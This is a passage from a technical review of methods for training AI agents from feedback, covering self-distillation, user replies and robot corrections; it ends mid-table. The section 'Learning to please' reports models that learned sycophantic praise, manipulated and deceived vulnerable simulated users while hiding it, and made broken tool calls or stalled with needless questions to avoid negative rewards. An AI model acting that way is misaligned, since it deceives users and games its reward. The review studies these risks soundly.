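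Ge and colleagues had a somewhat better result, with self-reflection raising a 7B Qwen model's success rate on ScienceWorld from 37.3% to 40.9%. This gain of 3.6 points is close to the 3.9 points that Zhang and colleagues had found with a model of the same size and family. Ge and colleagues' training set for self-reflection was twice as large as the one for imitation.

These experiments train on the explanation and the expert's action together, so they don't show what the explanation contributes by itself. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, trained a coding agent only on its explanations of its own attempts, with no expert to copy and no loss on its actions. After 20 updates, the share of tasks it solved in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, had risen from 44.2% to 49.2%. When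 the agent was asked to explain how to solve the task more directly, its later attempts also took 13% fewer steps. So learning to explain can change how an agent acts, though here the model saw available test results when it wrote the explanations.

Ge and colleagues' own method instead leaves the explanation out of the training target. The agent looks back at an attempt, writes a short lesson about a bad step, returns to that step and chooses again with the lesson in its prompt. Training then teaches it to make the new choice without the lesson. On ScienceWorld, the method matched self-reflection in single attempts, solving 40.5% of tasks after training on about 4,000 examples instead of 28,000. With 128 attempts per task, it solved 86.0% of tasks at least once, compared with 82.7% for self-reflection. The method also trains the agent to copy successful attempts, so unlike self-reflection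 it needs a way to recognise success.

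## SELF: learning from a copy of the model that has seen the outcome

*Hindsight self-distillation* puts the outcome of an action into the prompt of a copy of the model, measures how this changes the copy's probabilities for the action, and trains the agent toward the changed probabilities. Unlike Counterfactual Distillation, it does not have the agent write a lesson about a bad step and then choose again.

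### How one token changes

In the hotel booking example, the agent again types 03/04 for the third of April, but this time the page displays "Arrival: 4 March". Two versions of the model process this step. The *student* is the policy itself, and its prompt contains only the history h, which is the instruction and everything that happened before the action. The *teacher* is a copy whose prompt also contains the feedback f, here the new page. Feedback can also be an error message, a tool's output or a user's next message.

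Both versions compute probabilities for every token (a word or part of a word) of the recorded action a. At token j, let $p_j(v) = \pi_\theta(v \mid h, a_{<j})$ be the student's probability for a possible token v, and $q_j(v) = \pi_{\bar\theta}(v \mid h, f, a_{<j})$ the teacher's. Here $a_{<j}$ is the part of the recorded action before token j. For an action of L tokens, the loss is the average *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

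$$L_{\text{SD}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\sum_{v} p_j(v)\,\log\frac{p_j(v)}{q_j(v)}.$$

This loss trains only the student. The teacher's parameters $\bar\theta$ slowly follow the student's, for example by moving 1% of the way toward them after each update.

Say the first token can only be 03 or 04. The student gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the teacher, with "4 March" in its prompt, gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss at this token is

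$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.8} \approx 0.58.$$

One gradient step of size 1 lowers the logit for 03 by 0.47 and raises the logit for 04 by the same amount. This raises the student's probability for 04, the correct start, from 0.30 to 0.52.

Cloning the recorded action would have moved the same two logits by 0.3 in the opposite direction, because it treats 03 as the right answer. In self-distillation, the recorded action only determines the contexts in which the student and teacher are compared. The method resembles DAgger in this respect, except that a better-informed copy of the agent replaces the expert. But the teacher has to continue from the agent's text, which already begins with 03 by the second token, so the teacher can no longer produce the right date.

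The reverse divergence also changes rare choices slowly, since it weights each token by the student's probability. If the student gave 04 a probability of 0.001, the push on its logit would be about 0.008. The forward divergence, which weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, would push it by 0.8.

As with next-state prediction, a plain thank-you page would not have revealed the mistake.

### SDPO and its success labels

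Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduced this kind of training in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (January 2026). They call it Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) and describe it as reinforcement learning with rich feedback. The gradient has the same form as a policy gradient, with $\log q_j(v) - \log p_j(v)$ as the advantage of each token. In the example, the advantage is +0.98 for 04 and −1.25 for 03, whereas GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

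SDPO has no numerical reward in its loss, but it often uses success labels to decide what goes into the teacher's prompt. The model makes several attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the teacher's prompt includes it as a correct solution. Otherwise, the prompt includes the environment's output, such as a runtime error. On science questions and tool calls, where the environment returned only a score, the successful attempts were the only feedback.

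On programming problems, the program's output is informative by itself. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems, where it initially scored 27.9%. After 60 training steps, the model scored 39.9% when the teacher was given only the program's output, 42.6% when it was given only successful attempts, and 48.3% when it was given both. Even the output-only run depends on a checker, because the output reports failed tests.

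SDPO can also learn before it has any successes. In one experiment, SDPO trained the model separately on each of nine problems that it almost never solved. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the untrained model. The initial teacher solved almost none of the harder problems even with feedback in its prompt, so it can apparently identify bad tokens without being able to write a correct program.

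Two other results support the design. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful programs reached 42.7% accuracy, compared with 48.8% for SDPO. When the teacher always had the student's latest parameters, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 49.3% with a slowly updated teacher and 48.8% with a fixed one.

### What happened on new problems

SDPO scored 48.8% to GRPO's 41.2%, but Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that the models were trained and tested on the same problems, with only some of the test cases new. They split the problems in half and trained three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one half. On the other half, GRPO improved accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lowered it by 0.5 to 9.9 points.

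Models trained with SDPO learned something about the training problems, since their programs also passed many of the tests they hadn't trained on. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on those tests rose by 18.4 points. But the models didn't become better at programming in general. Similarly, training with SDPO on one of four science subjects lowered average accuracy on the other subjects and tool use by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO slightly raised it.

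The content of the extra information may matter less than expected. Adhinarta and colleagues also tested a related method whose teacher sees a reference solution to a maths problem. Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 65.0% on three competitions, compared with 65.1% when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem and 65.3% when it saw none.

SDPO may also suppress useful reasoning. Its answers to science and tool-use questions were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues count as an advantage because GRPO's answers often went in circles. But words such as "wait" can also mark where a model detects a mistake. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that SDPO suppressed such words in maths training, and that the score of one Qwen3 base model fell to zero within 20 steps. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026)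 found that the damage occurs mainly where the student's next token is uncertain. Its remedy mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of the original model, which improved average accuracy by up to 4.1%.

These experiments used single answers, not agents that act over many steps.

### SELF adds a prediction of the feedback

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, applied hindsight self-distillation to agents in October 2026. Their method, SELF, uses no rewards, outcome labels or stronger teacher. It adds the next-state prediction of implicit world modelling as a second loss, $L_{\text{env}}$, averaged over the tokens of the feedback:

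$$L_{\text{SELF}} = L_{\text{SD}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{env}}.$$

In the hotel example, the model learns that typing 03/04 leads to "4 March", and it also learns to choose more like a teacher that has read the resulting page. In each round, the current student collects traces and is trained on them with both losses.

They tested SELF on the retail part of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench and on AppWorld, where an agent writes code that operates several apps. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved:

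| Training | τ-bench Retail | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.7 |
| Distillation alone | 29.4 | not reported |
| Prediction alone | 20.1 | 5.5 |
| SDPO, without success labels | 30.4 | 20.2 |
| GRPO, with a task reward | 33.3 | 28.6 |
| SELF | 38.7 | 32.1 |

With Qwen3-8B, SELF reached 43.2% on τ-bench and 35.7% on AppWorld, compared with 39.1% and 32.1% for GRPO. The τ-bench figures count a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds.

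The 4B model's general abilities hardly changed. Its scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, stayed within about 0.1 points of the original. SDPO lowered the three scores by 1.5 to 3.4 points.

Guo and colleagues also measured the teacher's own performance. At each step, the student tried an action, the researchers restored the environment, and the teacher chose an action with the result of the student's attempt in its prompt. After training with distillation alone, the teacher solved 30.1% of τ-bench tasks and the student 29.4%. The teacher could barely use the result, so the student had little to learn from it. Adding the prediction loss raised the teacher's score to 46.7% and the student's to 38.7%.

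The prediction and distillation losses don't need to use the same traces. In a single run, training them on different attempts still gave 36.6% on τ-bench, compared with 38.6% for ordinary SELF. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning how the shop's tools respond in general.

More feedback can make the trained model worse. When the researchers also gave SDPO's teacher the correct outcome and a success label, the 4B model's score fell from 30.4% to 22.5%, below that of the untrained model, possibly because the student couldn't obtain this information itself. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, argues that extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it at test time but harmful if the student has to memorise it.

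### Why prediction alone made the agent worse

Early Experience trains the agent first to predict and then to imitate expert actions, which can repair any damage the prediction training did to how the agent acts. When Guo and colleagues removed the distillation loss from SELF, it had no such correction, so learning to write tool responses could change the model's actions.

The damage can also compound, because a worse policy makes less sensible tool calls and the next round trains on the responses to those calls. The paper's measurements fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. On a fixed set of steps from the original model, training on prediction alone raised prediction accuracy from 32% to 37% on τ-bench and lowered it from 11% to 9% on AppWorld. With distillation added, accuracy reached 73% and 56%, respectively.

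Prediction alone can help an agent that already acts well. Shrivastava and colleagues took an 8B terminal agent that had been trained with rewards and trained it for another 100 steps on the prediction loss alone. Its best scores rose by 3.8, 5.2 and 10.0 points on three sets of tasks and fell by 3.9 on a fourth. On the harder two of the three sets that improved, they trained only on attempts in which every tool call was valid. They warn that without this filter, the model may mostly learn to predict the results of its own failures.

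The starting policy therefore matters a lot. Without expert demonstrations or a reward-trained agent, a developer needs another loss to keep the actions sensible. SELF uses its distillation loss for this.

### How much the comparison with GRPO shows

Surprisingly, an agent trained without rewards beat one trained with them. SELF led by 5.4 points on τ-bench with the 4B model, and scores varied by less than 2 points across three runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lead.

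However, success within four attempts doesn't show how reliably an agent solves a task. SELF's single-attempt success rate could be anywhere from 9.7%, if it solved each task it ever solved only once in four attempts, to 38.7%, if it solved those tasks every time. The range for GRPO is 8.3% to 33.3%, so GRPO could still be the more reliable agent. Even the coin-flip reward that Che and colleagues tested greatly raised success over many attempts. The AppWorld result supports SELF and doesn't have this problem, but its percentages are consistent with 168 test tasks, which would make the lead about six tasks.

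The strength of the GRPO baseline is also unclear, because the paper lists training settings for SELF but not for GRPO. GRPO doesn't seem to have been held back by too little computing time, since it used 41.2 GPU-hours in total and SELF used 16.4. Still, which method does better can depend on how long they are trained. When Adhinarta and colleagues retrained the two Qwen3 models on programming problems, SDPO was ahead of GRPO after 80 steps, but GRPO had overtaken it by about step 160, even on the training problems.

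Guo and colleagues also didn't test SELF with feedback from the wrong step. Che and colleagues ran such a test on a related form of self-distillation, in which the teacher guides the student's prediction of the next state rather than its action. Success on ALFWorld rose from 11.5% to 29.3% when the teacher had the true next state, and to 26.7% when it had a mismatched one. Some of SELF's gain might likewise come from training effects that don't depend on what the feedback contains.

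The paper's better-supported finding is that adding prediction makes self-distillation work for these agents. The comparison behind this finding changes only one part of the method and shows a difference of 9.3 points. The evidence that SELF can replace a reward is weaker because it comes from testing two models, with at most 8 billion parameters, on two benchmarks.

### Feedback that doesn't match the step at fault

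A teacher can also give poor guidance when the feedback it receives is correct. Kara and Ersoy (2026) studied this in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, using Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems. In one condition, the teacher received a reference solution. In another, it received a critique written by a larger model with access to the reference solution. The critique copied the student's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and continued from there.

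Showing the teacher the reference solution lowered the probability it gave to nearly every token of the student's answer, even when the answer was fully correct, because the solution used different wording and notation. Training on these probabilities therefore mixes corrections with differences in style. Showing it the critique instead raised the probability of the correct steps and lowered it sharply just after the mistake. The critique worked better when it copied the correct steps than when it only said they were correct, because without the student's own words in its prompt, the teacher again gave other wording a higher probability.

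The student's average accuracy was 35.8% with the critique, 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint for each measure using those same problems. The lead over GRPO may also come from running the teacher, but not the student, in Qwen's thinking mode, a difference that Adhinarta and colleagues found can produce large gains on its own. This doesn't affect the comparison between the critique and the reference solution, since both used the same setup.

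For an agent, the useful feedback may arrive several actions too late. SELF's teacher receives only the response that directly follows an action. Suppose the hotel site accepts 03/04 and shows "4 March" only after the agent has chosen the number of guests and pressed Continue. The teacher's input then includes the displayed date when it evaluates the button press, but not when it evaluates the date entry. With the prediction loss, the model can still learn how the date entry affects the final page, because the entry is part of the history. A critique containing the trace up to the date field, followed by a corrected entry, would solve the problem, but someone or something would first have to find the mistake.

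### When an agent's own bad advice comes back

Some agents write their own feedback. After several attempts at a task, the model summarises what it learned as a short piece of advice, often called a *skill*, and the teacher receives this skill in its prompt. If the skill is wrong, the student learns the mistake. The updated model then writes the next skill, so the same mistake can return in later updates.

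Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECOS*, use task rewards to limit this. Their method groups similar observations from eight attempts at a task and estimates which commands led to better results from there. This gives each command an advantage A. If d is the average change in the log-probability of the command's tokens when the teacher has the skill, the method multiplies the teacher's guidance by

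$$m = 1 + \operatorname{sign}(d)\tanh(A/0.5).$$

When the teacher favours a command, its guidance counts 1.76 times as much as usual if the advantage is +0.5, and only 0.24 times as much if the advantage is −0.5. The method therefore weakens bad advice but never reverses it. The same advantages reward the model when the skills it writes favour better commands.

The researchers measured how often the teacher's unadjusted guidance agreed with the rewards, weighted by the strength of the guidance. At the end of training, the share in agreement was 47% on ALFWorld and 53% on the WebShop benchmark, which is about chance. The adjustment raised the shares to 57% and 74%. The measure is crude because it gives every command in an attempt the same credit, so a sensible command in a failed attempt counts as a bad one.

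A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ECOS solved 85.8% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 74.8% for GRPO. Removing both uses of the advantages lowered success from 91.5% to 85.0% on familiar ALFWorld tasks and from 75.0% to 72.7% on WebShop. WebShop success dropped much further, to 52.3%, when the teacher guided the student's written reasoning as well as its commands, probably because that reasoning relied on a skill the student didn't have.

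ECOS requires a reward because it trains the agent's full responses with GRPO. A stronger model, GPT-6.1 sol, also wrote the reflections and skills for its initial training. In the published results used for comparison, self-distillation alone solved 28.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 3.1% of WebShop tasks, while GRPO alone solved 75.0% and 63.3% with the same 3B model. These results suggest that the reward contributes substantially to performance.

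## Learning from users' next messages

If an agent books a hotel room for the wrong month, the hotel's thank-you page doesn't show the mistake, but the user might point it out by replying "No, I said the third of April". A deployed assistant receives many replies like this and often no other feedback. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained language models on such replies without rewards, labels or a judge. They used SDPO, the self-distillation method described above, and put the user's next message in the teacher's prompt.

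### One complaint, token by token

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The method adds this reply to the original prompt and describes it as a future message that should guide the answer. The model then rescores each token of its old answer instead of writing a new one. If a token's probability is $p$ without the reply and $q$ with it, its training signal is SDPO's advantage, $\log q - \log p$. Training makes the token more likely if this signal is positive and less likely if it is negative.

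Suppose the model first gave "YES" a probability of 0.8, and gives it 0.9 after seeing the complaint. The signal for "YES" is then +0.12. After "YES", the model could add a comma or stop, and it gave the comma a probability of 0.6. With the complaint in view, the comma's probability is 0.05, so its signal is −2.48. One gradient step of size 1 lowers the comma's probability from 0.60 to 0.17, so the model will usually stop after "YES". The words after the comma probably matter less, because even a model that has read the complaint is likely to finish a sentence it has started.

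Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, this training implicitly maximises the user's unstated reward. One assumption is that the model treats the user's reply as a Bayesian would, raising the probability of answers that tend to draw such a reply. Their own example doesn't fit this assumption. People write "I said YES or NO only" after long answers, so a Bayesian who read the complaint would conclude that the answer was probably long, whereas the real model treats the complaint as an instruction and shortens its answer. Even if the assumptions hold, the average signal is the reward minus a term that also depends on the answer, so a better answer doesn't necessarily get a higher signal.

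### How people differ from software

Users choose whether to reply, whereas a form that rejects an impossible date does so every time. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 real conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages, though praise was rare. Feedback can look much like an ordinary request. When they asked GPT-4o mini to identify the feedback, it found only 36%, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

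Some replies reflect one person's taste. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. In the paper, a language model classified only 47.9% of real feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

Users can also be wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a model was told its answers to chemistry questions were wrong, whether or not they were, it abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. Self-distillation could make the model abandon correct answers permanently, because the teacher is the model's own reaction to the reply. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), whether a challenged model gives up a correct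 answer or fixes a wrong one depends on how much it can write before it answers. A teacher that only rescores an old answer writes nothing first, so it may be especially likely to give up correct answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test mistaken replies.

Real replies are still useful on the whole. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise their answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing it raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. A judge model decided which issues were resolved, and its verdicts matched a human check only weakly on these real conversations. They matched well on answers into which the researchers had inserted errors, where seeing the complaint raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 42.7% to 77.9%.

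### Training on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on WildFeedback, about 20,000 conversations that other researchers had selected from the WildChat dataset because they contained signs of feedback. About 6,000 had no second user message. The other 14,000 contained around 50,000 answers that users replied to. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written these answers, so the models in training were rescoring text they hadn't written.

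The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, unlike IFEval and MMLU-Pro, use a judge model to compare answers.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, maths and coding | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
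| Olmo3-7B, after fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small, and the paper gives no error bars for them. The models kept their other abilities, except that Qwen3-4B lost 1.2 points in maths and coding. On three further tests of knowledge and common sense, Qwen3-8B's scores changed by less than 0.3 points.

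Copying the logged answers doesn't explain the improvement, since ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval and from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval. This baseline is weak, though, because some of the answers came from an older model and users had often complained about them.

Selecting conversations with feedback helped. Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points on AlpacaEval when trained on the selected conversations, but only 1.4 points when trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, which also lowered its maths and coding score by 0.6 points.

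Kleine Buening and colleagues also looked at replies unrelated to the answer. In one example, the user asks for 27 times 4 after the model drafts an email. The signal was close to zero for every token, so such replies should do little harm. In some other cases it was slightly positive, so a change of subject can count as mild approval. Treating it as approval may be reasonable on average, but users may also change the subject because they haven't noticed a mistake, such as the wrong month in a hotel booking.

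These are illustrative examples, not a training experiment. A stronger test would train on each answer paired with a reply from a different conversation, just as Che and colleagues trained on mismatched page observations. This would show how much of the improvement depends on what the users wrote.

### Adapting to one user

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested personalisation with simulated users. One, played by Qwen3-8B, wanted concise, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200, in over 95%. These results matched or exceeded those of the original model with the user's preferences written in its prompt. In another run, the user's preferences flipped to their opposites after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted to the new ones.

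A third experiment introduced three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and the model kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) later used the same kind of training as a baseline in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*. Also tested with a simulated user, this baseline beat the untrained models in 84.5–89.0% of comparisons. The researchers object that it is unclear which preferences a model has learned from the raw conversations. Their own method writes the preferences down as explicit guesses, which usually improved the results by a few points at most.

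These tests are easier than real use. The simulated user comments on every answer, and only about the preferences in its profile. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments, the judge is also told not to consider whether an answer is correct, so a model could win while becoming less accurate. In *COPE*, Cao, Yao and colleagues (2026) let simulated users give feedback after only 25%, 50% or 75% of interactions. Their method uses reinforcement learning and has the model predict the missing ratings. It scored 4.58 out of 10 with the least feedback and 4.74 with the most, compared with 2.36 without training, so feedback may not need to be frequent.

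### OpenClaw-RL: a vote and a hint

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, use the next message in two ways. Their system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people are using it. After each action, a judge model reads the user's reply or the tool's output and produces up to two things:

- **A vote** of +1, 0 or −1 on whether the action succeeded. Training uses this as a reward, so this half is reinforcement learning.
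- **A hint**, if the reply contains a useful correction, such as that the assistant should have checked a file first. The hint goes into the teacher's prompt, so this half is imitation of a better-informed copy, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, except that the judge first condenses the reply.

The vote applies equally to every token of an answer. After the complaint about "YES, water is wet.", a vote of −1 lowers the probability of the correct word "YES" along with the rest. The hint can separate the correct word from the rest, but not every reply contains a hint. OpenClaw-RL uses both, adding the vote and hint losses with equal weight. To keep training stable, it limits how strongly the hint can affect any token. It also generates three hints and picks the one whose likely next words overlap most with the model's own.

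Wang and colleagues simulated a student who wanted homework solutions without obvious AI formatting, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted how many sessions it took for the model's first answer to suit the user three times in a row. The table shows averages over the three users and five runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Mem0 stores notes about the user instead of training the model.

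| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Vote and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Vote only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Most of the learning here comes from the vote, and the hint speeds it up. With separate models, training was no faster than keeping notes, but notes take up space in every later prompt. The shared model learned faster, perhaps because the three preferences were compatible. Wang and colleagues didn't test what happens when two users of the same model want opposite things.

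Success again depended on style. For instance, the teaching assistant's model had to write grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher's model had to use warm phrases such as "well done!"

### Learning to please

Before training, one of the teacher's comments said only that the correct answer was 189 hours. Afterwards, the model wrote several paragraphs with emojis, called the work brilliant and praised the student for not dividing by 4, a step the problem had never required. The simulated teacher had asked for this, but it isn't obviously better feedback for the student.

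The judge's design adds to this risk. Its published prompt includes the assistant's output and the reply but not the user's original request, so the judge often can't determine whether the answer was right. The prompt also makes the judge count any request for a change as a failure and any tool output without an error as a success. The judge would therefore give the wrong booking a vote of +1, because the hotel's thank-you page contains no error.

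Reinforcement learning on user approval can have worse effects than excessive praise. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models trained on simulated user feedback reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, which made the problem hard to detect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) addresses a milder problem, showing theoretically that training on preferences increases agreement with users when agreeable answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers.

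Some evidence also comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool. It retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison on live users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. But according to a daily.dev summary of the company's post, the model also learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

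These findings apply most directly to OpenClaw-RL's votes. Self-distillation has no score to maximise, so a trick that wins praise is reinforced only if reading the praise makes the model more likely to write the same thing. That probably weakens the incentive to manipulate. But a user could still thank the model for a flattering falsehood, and the teacher could then give that falsehood a higher probability. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who disliked filler praise, and the model learned to leave it out. They didn't test a user who enjoys flattery.

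### Deliberate steering, consent and privacy

Some users will try to change the model on purpose. Liu and colleagues found that people sometimes praise a model for complying with a harmful request, and that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that users' ratings alone can cause lasting changes to a model for everyone who uses it, even when most other feedback is benign.

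Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish harmful from helpful feedback. They suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets a reply, but they didn't test this. Wang and colleagues call for better filtering of training data and didn't test any defence against malicious users either.

WildChat users received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, but users of an ordinary assistant may not expect their complaints to become training data. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that such training needs transparency, consent and oversight. Wang and colleagues warn that a personal model may store private information and become a target for attacks. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to real conversations, leaves privacy to future work.

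Next-state prediction trains the model to write the user's messages, including any names and addresses in them. Self-distillation avoids this because its loss covers only the assistant's words. But an assistant's answers often repeat such details, and neither Kleine Buening and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured how much private information a trained model reveals.

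## SeRA: replacing a robot's recorded actions with better ones

A person supervising a robot can take over the controls when it makes a mistake, whereas a chatbot's user can only describe the mistake. In *interactive imitation learning*, the robot works on its own until the person sees it going wrong. The person then steers it through the difficult part and hands back control. The person's actions are good training targets, but most of the trace records the robot's own actions, which may be skilful, clumsy or the cause of the trouble.

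### Copying the robot's better actions

HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to step in, clones only the human actions. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*. IWR clones the robot's actions too, but draws equal numbers of human and robot actions for training. If the robot took 900 of 1,000 recorded actions, each human action counts nine times as much as each robot action.

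In a simulated task where a robot arm inserts a rod into a ring, IWR reached a final success rate of 87.3%, compared with 75.3% for HG-DAgger, which discards the robot's actions. Keeping those actions without IWR's balancing did no better, at 74.7%. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that the robot's actions keep the new policy close to the old one, so the robot still reaches the places where the person has shown it what to do and is less likely to develop new mistakes elsewhere.

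Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also use the timing of the interventions. They assume that the robot was already doing something wrong just before the person stepped in. Their operator took about two seconds to react, roughly the time of 15 robot actions, so their system, Sirius, gives the 15 actions before each intervention a weight of zero. It weights the interventions so that they make up half of the training data. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest.

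Suppose a dataset consists of 20% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 10% robot actions from just before an intervention and 60% other robot actions. Each intervention action gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, each demonstrated action a weight of 1, and each of the other robot actions a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than earlier methods, though only one person supervised the robot in each task.

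*Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) presents CEILing, a method that leaves more of the choice to the person, who presses a button when the robot's behaviour is no longer worth copying. IWR and Sirius have no such button and treat an action as good enough to copy if nobody stepped in, or if nobody stepped in soon afterwards.

That assumption is risky because people get distracted, or wait to see whether the robot will recover (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026, *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*). If someone takes over just before a vehicle hits a tree, the mistake that took it off course may have happened much earlier. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot and found that they stepped in when progress had stalled for a while. The robot's individual actions at those moments were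 about as good as at other times.

### New actions for old states

*Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, November 2026) introduces SeRA (Set-valued Relabeling of Autonomous experience), which keeps the states that the robot visited but replaces the actions it took there. After more human corrections, a later version of the policy may act well in a state that an earlier version handled badly. SeRA therefore uses the later policy in place of DAgger's expert, and the new information comes from the corrections.

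The policy plans in *chunks* of 16 actions. For each recorded chunk in which the person didn't control every step, SeRA does the following:

1. The latest policy proposes a new chunk for the recorded state.
2. SeRA compares this proposal with those of other saved versions of the policy. It accepts an action only if there are at least ten versions and they nearly agree, and it rejects everything in the chunk after the first disagreement.
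3. It draws a set of acceptable actions around each accepted proposal.
4. It trains the policy to act within these sets. Where a chunk begins with human actions, it uses those instead of proposals, and it leaves rejected steps out of the loss.

Agreement doesn't prove that a proposal is right, because successive versions can share a mistake. This is why the target is a set and not a single action. The idea comes from *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025), and Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (SDP), extended it to policies that plan in chunks. If $a^+$ is the better action and $a^-$ the robot's own, the set is

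$$\hat{A} = \{a : \|a - a^+\| \le r\,\|a^+ - a^-\|\}.$$

SeRA sets r to 1 for a policy's proposals and, in simulation, to 0.1 for human corrections, which it treats as more reliable. When r is 0, the set contains only $a^+$, and training is ordinary behaviour cloning.

Suppose the robot once moved its gripper to (0, 0), measured in centimetres, and the latest policy proposes (3, 4). These points are 5 cm apart, so every position within 5 cm of (3, 4) is acceptable. If the best position is (3, 6), this set includes it, whereas cloning the proposal would teach the robot to miss by 2 cm. If a person had moved the gripper to (3, 4), the radius would be only 0.5 cm.

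SeRA then samples a target from the current policy, restricted to the set. If the policy already acts within the set, the target is a sample of its own behaviour, and copying it changes nothing on average. Training therefore only discourages actions outside the set.

The method assumes that the set contains an optimal action, so the proposal must be at least as close to that action as to the recorded one. The assumption fails when the later policies repeat the old mistake. The proposal is then nearly the same as the recorded action, so the radius shrinks to almost zero and the policy learns to copy the mistake almost exactly.

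### When copying is worse than ignoring

Li and colleagues tested SeRA on five simulated tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block into position and lifting an object with two arms. In the online tests, each method collected its own data with a simulated teacher. In the offline tests, all methods trained on the same recorded data. The comparison methods were versions of SDP, which by itself learns only from chunks where the teacher controlled every step. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the five tasks:

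| Method | Use of the robot's own experience | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP | None | 87.6 | 91.6 |
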